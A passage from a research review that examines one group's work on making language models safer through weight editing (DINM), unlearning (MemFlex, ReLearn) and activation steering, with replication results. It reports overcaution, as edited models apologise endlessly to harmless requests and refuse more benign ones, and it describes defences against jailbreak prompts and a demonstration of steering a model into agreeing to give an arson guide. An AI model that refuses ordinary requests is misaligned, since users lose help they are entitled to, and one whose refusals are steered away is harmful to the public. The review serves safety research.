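| Instruction alone | 63.41 | 55.33 | 62.22 | 74.81 |
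| Edit alone | 98.91 | 52.17 | 95.40 | 60.60 |
| Both | 96.55 | 77.54 | 99.56 | 93.59 |

The edit alone works very well against the attack prompt used to make it, even when the question is new. Against a new attack prompt it is much weaker, and the instruction alone does better on both models. Much of what the model learns from the edit therefore seems to be how to refuse one style of attack. Combining the two works far better than using either alone, so the edit still helps against new attacks. However, the instruction alone achieves more than half of the improvement, and it is one line of text that anyone can add without changing the weights.

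When the researchers replaced that line with one that explicitly told the model to refuse unsafe requests, Llama-2's score on the original questions with new attacks rose from 77.28 to 90.89 per cent. On Mistral, the stronger wording also reduced general performance.

Wang and colleagues also tested the choice of layer. When they edited a random layer, DINM's average score across defence success and the four kinds of generalization fell from 88.59 to 80.26 on Llama-2 and from 96.55 to 67.88 on Mistral. They conclude that locating the toxic layer is very important. For Mistral, though, the "random" result is identical to their result for editing layer 1. Layer 15 gave 76.73 and layer 31 gave 77.57. The last layer was clearly the best of those they tried, but DINM chose it for every Mistral case, so always editing the last layer would have worked just as well as locating the toxic one. Removing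 the penalty that protects ordinary answers made little difference to safety or question answering.

### Does the edit erase anything?

Wang and colleagues argue that SFT and DPO steer the computation around the toxic region, while DINM begins to erase it. To test this on Mistral, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's vectors associated with toxic online comments. They measured how closely the weights in the edited matrix matched that direction. The match fell by 2.72 per cent after DINM but barely changed after SFT and DPO.

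By this measure, more than 97 per cent of the toxicity is still there, even though the method stops nearly all the attacks in the test. A small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour, but this is also true of DPO. The probe may also be measuring the wrong thing, because it was trained on abusive comments, and a harmful answer, such as one about where to sell stolen art, can be polite.

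The researchers' other evidence is that SFT and DPO changed the activations entering the matrix, while DINM did not. But DINM changes nothing before that matrix, so the activations entering it had to stay the same for the same input. The result confirms where the edit took place, but it cannot show that the edit removed harmful knowledge. Wang and colleagues call their account of the mechanism hypothetical and write that DINM reduces toxicity only "to a certain extent".

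Later work also complicates the idea of a toxic region. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model. Setting the 256 feed-forward units most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the feed-forward layers. They agree that DPO barely changes the weights, but their results contradict the view that it works mainly by suppressing a few toxic units. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports that toxicity lies in a small set of directions shared by many layers. If so, an edit to one layer would leave those directions intact in the others.

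### Tests by other researchers

The group listed several limits of its work: repetitive text, tests on only two models, and no tests of many edits at once or in sequence. Other researchers have since tested DINM on more models.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, tested the group's method again on Llama-2 and Mistral. Averaged over the same five measures as in the group's ablation, it scored 95.20 per cent on Llama-2, better than the original 88.59. On Mistral, the test did not reproduce the group's best result, with a score of 74.84 compared with 96.55. Most of the loss was on new attack prompts. When the questions were also new, the score was 51.00 instead of 93.59. Dong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

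Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, added a measure that SafeEdit lacked. They gave the model harmless instructions before and after the edit and compared the meaning of its answers. On Llama-3-8B, DINM reached 99.40 per cent for defence generalization, but the similarity score for harmless answers was only 3.92 out of 100. When someone asked what to cook for a sick girlfriend, the edited model apologised over and over. The quiz score had hardly changed, at 62.98 compared with 64.83 before the edit, so a quiz is a poor check for this kind of damage. The harmless-answer score was 13.55 on Llama-2 and 66.16 on a newer Mistral model. (Their safety scores for DINM on Llama-2 match the group's to the last digit, so they are probably not a new measurement.)

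Lu and colleagues were promoting their own method, ToxEdit, which suggests a way around the problem. It keeps the original matrix and adds an edited copy, and a classifier inside the model sends only harmful requests to the copy. On Llama-3-8B, ToxEdit achieved 98.55 per cent generalization and a harmless-answer score of 95.36, which fell to 6.71 without the classifier. Most of the protection for ordinary users therefore came from detecting harmful requests. The classifier needed thousands of training examples in the main experiment, so the method loses part of the appeal of editing from one example.

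Repetition can also make an edit look safer than it is. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested DINM on six models and found that many "safe" answers were one word or phrase repeated endlessly, which they call pseudo-detoxification. In their first experiment, almost all the output from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B was repetition of this kind. That experiment applied the training settings Chen's group had used for Llama-2 to every model. Chen's group had used a learning rate 50 times smaller for Mistral, so the result probably exaggerates how badly a carefully configured DINM performs on that model.

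Dong, Tang and colleagues then chose the best settings for each model and made ten edits in a row, counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Failures fell steadily as the edits accumulated only on Llama-2. Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3-8B became very repetitive, and Ministral gave more unsafe answers than before. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after eight edits. Editing to remove harmful answers therefore causes problems sooner than editing facts, which usually damaged models only after dozens or hundreds of edits.

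Editing worked well on Qwen2-7B when edits were made one at a time. Human judges found 88 unsafe answers to 100 English attacks before editing and 3 afterwards. Edits made in English also worked on Chinese attacks, where unsafe answers fell from 90 to 2. On most of the other models, the effect carried over poorly to other languages. Dong, Tang and colleagues did not check whether Qwen2-7B still answered harmless requests.

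Newer methods try to make the edit more precise. In *EVA*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise DINM for changing too much of a layer at once. Their method returns to ROME's approach, but uses the harmful word in a request, such as "hack", as the key instead of the subject of a fact. Another language model picks out this word, and EVA then calculates a weight change that links the key to a refusal while limiting changes to the answers to harmless questions. The researchers report fewer successful attacks than with rival defences and almost no loss of general ability, both on text-only models and on models that also read images.

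## Why did the group also turn to unlearning and steering?

Editing replaces one answer with another, so it is poorly suited to removing an answer altogether. The group therefore took up unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen material from a trained model. Edits are also hard to adjust or undo once they are in the weights, so the group took up activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. Both methods share the main difficulty of editing, which is that stronger changes do more damage to the model's other abilities.

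### Erasing private facts

KnowEdit, the group's 2024 benchmark, includes a small privacy test. The model can answer a question such as "What is John Smith's address?", and the edit should make it reply "I don't know" without changing its other answers. Zhang and colleagues got that reply in 85 per cent of cases with ROME, but only 50.31 per cent of the unrelated answers stayed the same. FT-M, the fine-tuning method that did well on facts, scored 75 and 47 per cent on the same two measures. SERAC kept every unrelated answer but erased nothing. ROME's 85 per cent may overstate how much it erased, since a model that replies "I don't know" can still have the address in its weights.

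Unlearning should also leave intact the knowledge a model ought to keep. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) give the example of J.K. Rowling. A model should forget where she lives but still be able to name her best-known book, and existing methods tended to erase both facts. The researchers' benchmark, KnowUnDo, therefore tests both forgetting and retention for the same person or book. For invented authors, the model should forget their parents and their email and postal addresses, but keep their names, genres, birth details and awards. For 30 popular books, it should stop rewriting or extending the text, which may infringe copyright, but still review and recommend the books. The researchers based these distinctions on US copyright law and on Californian and European privacy law.

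The usual method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, so each step makes the private answer less probable. Tian and colleagues first taught Llama-2-7B-Chat about the invented authors and then tried to make it forget the private answers. Gradient ascent removed 96.56 per cent of them, but the model kept only 2.5 per cent of the answers it should have kept. Adding ordinary training on those answers raised the share kept to 66.02 per cent, and the model still forgot 90.38 per cent of the private ones.

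The group's own method, MemFlex, tries to limit the damage by choosing where to train.

1. *Find what forgetting would change.* MemFlex takes a private question, swaps in a random answer and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which training would move each weight. It does this five times and averages the results to get G_U.
2. *Find what keeping depends on.* It repeats the procedure with the questions to keep and gets G_R.
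3. *Select modules.* It picks the parts of the model where cos(G_U, G_R) < μ and the size of G_U is greater than σ, with μ and σ set by the researchers. The cosine is close to 1 when both gradients point the same way, so the first condition leaves out modules where forgetting would disturb the knowledge to keep. The second leaves out modules that hardly matter to the private answers.
4. *Unlearn there only.* All other weights stay frozen.

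On the privacy questions, MemFlex removed 82.95 per cent of the answers it was meant to remove and kept 81.80 per cent of those it was meant to keep. On the copyright questions, it removed all the targeted answers and kept 80.18 per cent of the others, while the next best method kept 64.09 per cent. This is the best balance in the comparison, but about one in six private answers remained, which is a lot if a person has a legal right to deletion.

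Tian and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to recognise questions that the model should not answer. It scored 83.63 per cent for forgetting and 96.29 per cent for keeping, better than MemFlex on both. But when they put "You are a helpful assistant" in front of each question, its forgetting score dropped to 51.25 per cent. MemFlex held up better under the same change.

### Giving the model something else to answer

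Reverse training lowers the probability of the private answer without supplying another one. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a seesaw, in which other words become more likely as the private word becomes less likely. Those words may be sensitive too, or random. A model trained this way repeated the word "at" when asked for someone's address. Chen is one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

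ReLearn uses ordinary training instead. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes variations of each private question and a vague but relevant answer to each. For instance, the model should learn to answer "How can fans contact Priya Gupta?" by saying that fans can use conventional electronic channels. A check rejects answers that introduce new private details. The training mixes these examples with an equal amount of general text, adds the answers the model should keep, and applies a KL penalty like DINM's.

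The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat on KnowUnDo's privacy questions and on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a method related to DPO that trains only on the answers to avoid. In this comparison, both rival methods also trained on the answers to keep.

| Method | KnowUnDo, forgotten | KnowUnDo, kept | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, kept |
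|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 6 | 100 | 22 |
| NPO | 99 | 45 | 100 | 54 |
| ReLearn | 88 | 74 | 81 | 98 |

The forgetting score counts an answer as forgotten if it contains few of the original details or contradicts them, so gibberish scores very well. Three volunteers rated the answers from 1 to 5. They gave ReLearn 4.30 for forgetting, 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency, and gave a version of NPO 4.82 for forgetting but only 1.22 for relevance and 1.18 for fluency. ReLearn also held up better when the weights were stored in a less precise number format, which cut NPO's forgetting score by 18.2 per cent and gradient ascent's by 9.7 per cent, while ReLearn's rose slightly. The same happened with a jailbreak prompt. However, ReLearn needs extra data, which took over a million input tokens for KnowUnDo alone.

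It is less clear that the private facts are gone. ReLearn teaches the model to give a vague answer, and the tests check that it does. A harder test is to fine-tune the model on the deleted material and see how fast the model relearns it. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 models were trained to forget material through gradient ascent, NPO or answering "I don't know", but they quickly regained it in this kind of test. A model retrained without the material learned it more slowly, which suggests that the other models still had some of it in their weights. ReLearn also trains the model to give a substitute answer, so it may share this weakness.

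The group entered SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition on unlearning sensitive content, and came second of 26 teams. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained one model that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, then merged their weight changes much as WISE merges its side memories. One measure in the competition was a membership inference attack, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether a given text was in its training data. The ideal score is 0.5, the same as random guessing. In the group's own tests, the two models scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model scored 0.501. The group has also proposed "model kinship", a measure of how similar two models are, as a guide to which ones to merge.

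Despite that seemingly near-perfect result, the merged model often wrote only "6 6 6", even when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The private data had been full of digits, and repeating one was an easy way to meet the training objective. On 50 common-knowledge questions, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The good result on the attack also did not carry over to the organisers' hidden data, where the entry scored 0.487 overall and the top entry scored 0.706. Xu and colleagues report these problems openly and argue that researchers cannot tell from the standard scores whether unlearning has worked.

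### Steering a running model

Steering avoids permanent changes to the model. An edit such as DINM's has a fixed strength, so users can't weaken it if it causes needless refusals. In *EasyEdit2*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the group's EasyEdit software to make changes that apply only while the model runs. Users can strengthen or weaken these changes, combine them, or switch them off.

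Most steps inside a language model multiply a vector of activations h by a matrix W and add a fixed vector b. Steering adds one more term:

h′ = Wh + b + mv

Here v is a direction that stands for some quality, such as politeness, and m is the strength. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a simple way to find v. It runs the model on pairs of texts, one with the quality and one without, and averages the differences between their activations.

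That difference can also reflect unrelated ways in which the texts differ. Steering Target Atoms, which the group introduced in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), tries to filter these out with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method steers with only the features that belong to the target, the "atoms". One argument for it is that prompts take skill to write and can fail after small changes in wording, whereas steering acts on the activations directly.

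The safety results in *EasyEdit2* are modest. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B 1,200 openings from a standard toxicity test and measured the percentage of continuations that an automatic scorer rated below 0.5 for toxicity. The figure was 58.29 per cent without steering and 63.55 per cent with Steering Target Atoms. CAA, the simpler method that Steering Target Atoms builds on, reached 64.72 per cent, so the cleaning brought no gain here. An automatically written prompt hardly helped, at 58.96 per cent. Like the probe in the DINM experiments, this test measures abusive language, not harmful advice.

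For refusals, the paper has only a demonstration, in which steering made a model less safe. Most released models already refuse harmful requests, so Xu and colleagues steered one into agreeing to give a guide to arson. Whoever runs the model can choose to steer it toward refusing or complying. Xu and colleagues also warn users that a larger m does not reliably improve the result and can make the output unstable.

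### The price of stronger control

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, a paper from February 2026, set out to explain that instability. They start by putting steering and weight changes into one formula:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only b. LoRA, the lightweight form of fine-tuning used in the earlier experiments, changes only W, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both. In each case, m₁ and m₂ determine how far the layer's output moves. Steering adds the same vector whatever the input, while a weight change adds m₁ΔW·h, which depends on h. This dependence lets ROME target a single subject, which a plain steering vector cannot do.

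The paper then separates two effects that people often measure together. *Preference* is how strongly the model leans towards the wanted quality, and *utility* is whether it still produces a sensible answer to the prompt. For each prompt the researchers take a matched pair of answers, one with the quality and one without. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model assigns to them, then

preference log-odds = ln(P₊ / P₋)

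utility log-odds = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

In a hypothetical example, a model gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.06 and the unwanted one 0.02. The preference log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. Together the answers have a probability of 0.08, so the utility log-odds are ln(0.08/0.92), or about −2.44. Stronger steering then changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, which doubles the preference log-odds to 2.20 and lowers the utility log-odds to −4.60. The wanted answer is now more likely relative to the unwanted one, but the model is much less likely to give it, because most of the two answers' probability has moved to other outputs.

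"Elsewhere" can include good answers that are worded differently, and this measure counts those as failures. The measure is therefore better for tracking one model as m changes than as an absolute score.

Xu and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on tasks that included psychopathic personality traits and power-seeking. Steering, LoRA and fine-tuning gave similarly shaped curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line while m was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved further from 0 in either direction.

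Their explanation is that training prepares the later layers for a limited region of possible activations. A small push keeps the activations in or near that region, while a large one produces activations that the later layers cannot handle. Formulas based on this idea fit the measured curves well, though a good fit does not show that the idea is right. The researchers also used it to design SPLIT, a training method meant to raise preference while protecting utility, and they report that it balances the two better than existing methods. If they are right about the shared pattern, moving from edits to steering makes the trade-off easier to adjust but does not remove it.

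### Is steering better than asking?

A user can also simply tell a model to behave differently. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (March 2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches with a benchmark called SteerEval, which covers language style, sentiment and personality, each at three levels of detail. In one personality example, the model should express autonomy at the first level, do so by describing self-directed choices at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target quality, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score pulls it down sharply.

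The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains. RePS trains its steering vector, DiffMean uses an average difference like CAA does, and PCA uses the main direction of variation.

| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
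| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

(The averages by level come from the paper's full results. Its text gives slightly lower figures for the steering methods.)

For general aims, the two better steering methods did as well as a prompt. They fell behind as the target became more specific, and DiffMean almost never produced the exact wording. This is not very surprising, since a prompt can name the word. Steering did better than prompting in some cases, such as the manner of expressing personality, where RePS scored 3.48, ahead of both kinds of prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same overall pattern.

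SteerEval contains no harmful requests, so it does not show which approach is safer. In an attack, the user writes part of the prompt and tries to override the developer's instructions. Steering might be more useful there, because the user's text can't change the steering vector, but SteerEval does not test this.

### From steering back to weights

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, tested steering as a defence against attacks and found that it worked better when turned into an edit. They start with a steering vector for refusal and measure how far each attention head and feed-forward unit pushes in that direction. They then strengthen the parts that push towards refusal, weaken those that push against it, and leave the rest alone. Each change is rank-one, like ROME's, and needs no further training.

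Llama-2-70B-Chat refused an average of 97.0% of harmful requests across two kinds of attack, up from 66.6%. Utility, the average score on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, fell from 51.8 to 35.7. The mathematics score dropped most, from 48.3 to 26.9. With ordinary steering, the refusal rate reached at most 79.4%, with utility at 37.9. Sun and colleagues had ranked their settings by the target behaviour, refusal, so a gentler setting might have reduced utility less.

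The side effects also depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model, safety rose from 73.9 to 98.2 while utility fell only from 76.6 to 76.0. On the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, safety rose from 49.9 to 88.1, but refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests also rose, from 60.1 to 66.4 per cent. Steering did worse on both measures at its stronger settings. Sun and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, on Llama 2, and it raised safety only from 49.9 to 50.3. AlphaEdit changed a single layer, and refusal seems to depend on parts spread across many layers.

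### Detecting and measuring

Some of the group's other work does not change the model's weights, but looks for problems in what the model knows or writes. ChineseHarm-Bench tests whether models can recognise harmful Chinese text, in categories such as gambling, fraud and abuse. It includes written rules from the labelling work, and giving these to smaller models helps them catch up with larger ones. SciKnowEval tests scientific knowledge at five levels, from recall to practical application. One level covers safety, including whether a model recognises dangerous scientific requests. UniHD, released as part of the group's EasyDetect software, checks the claims in a multimodal model's answer with outside tools such as object detectors and web search. KnowPAT does change the weights, using preference training and a knowledge graph to teach a model which answers to favour in a specialised field.
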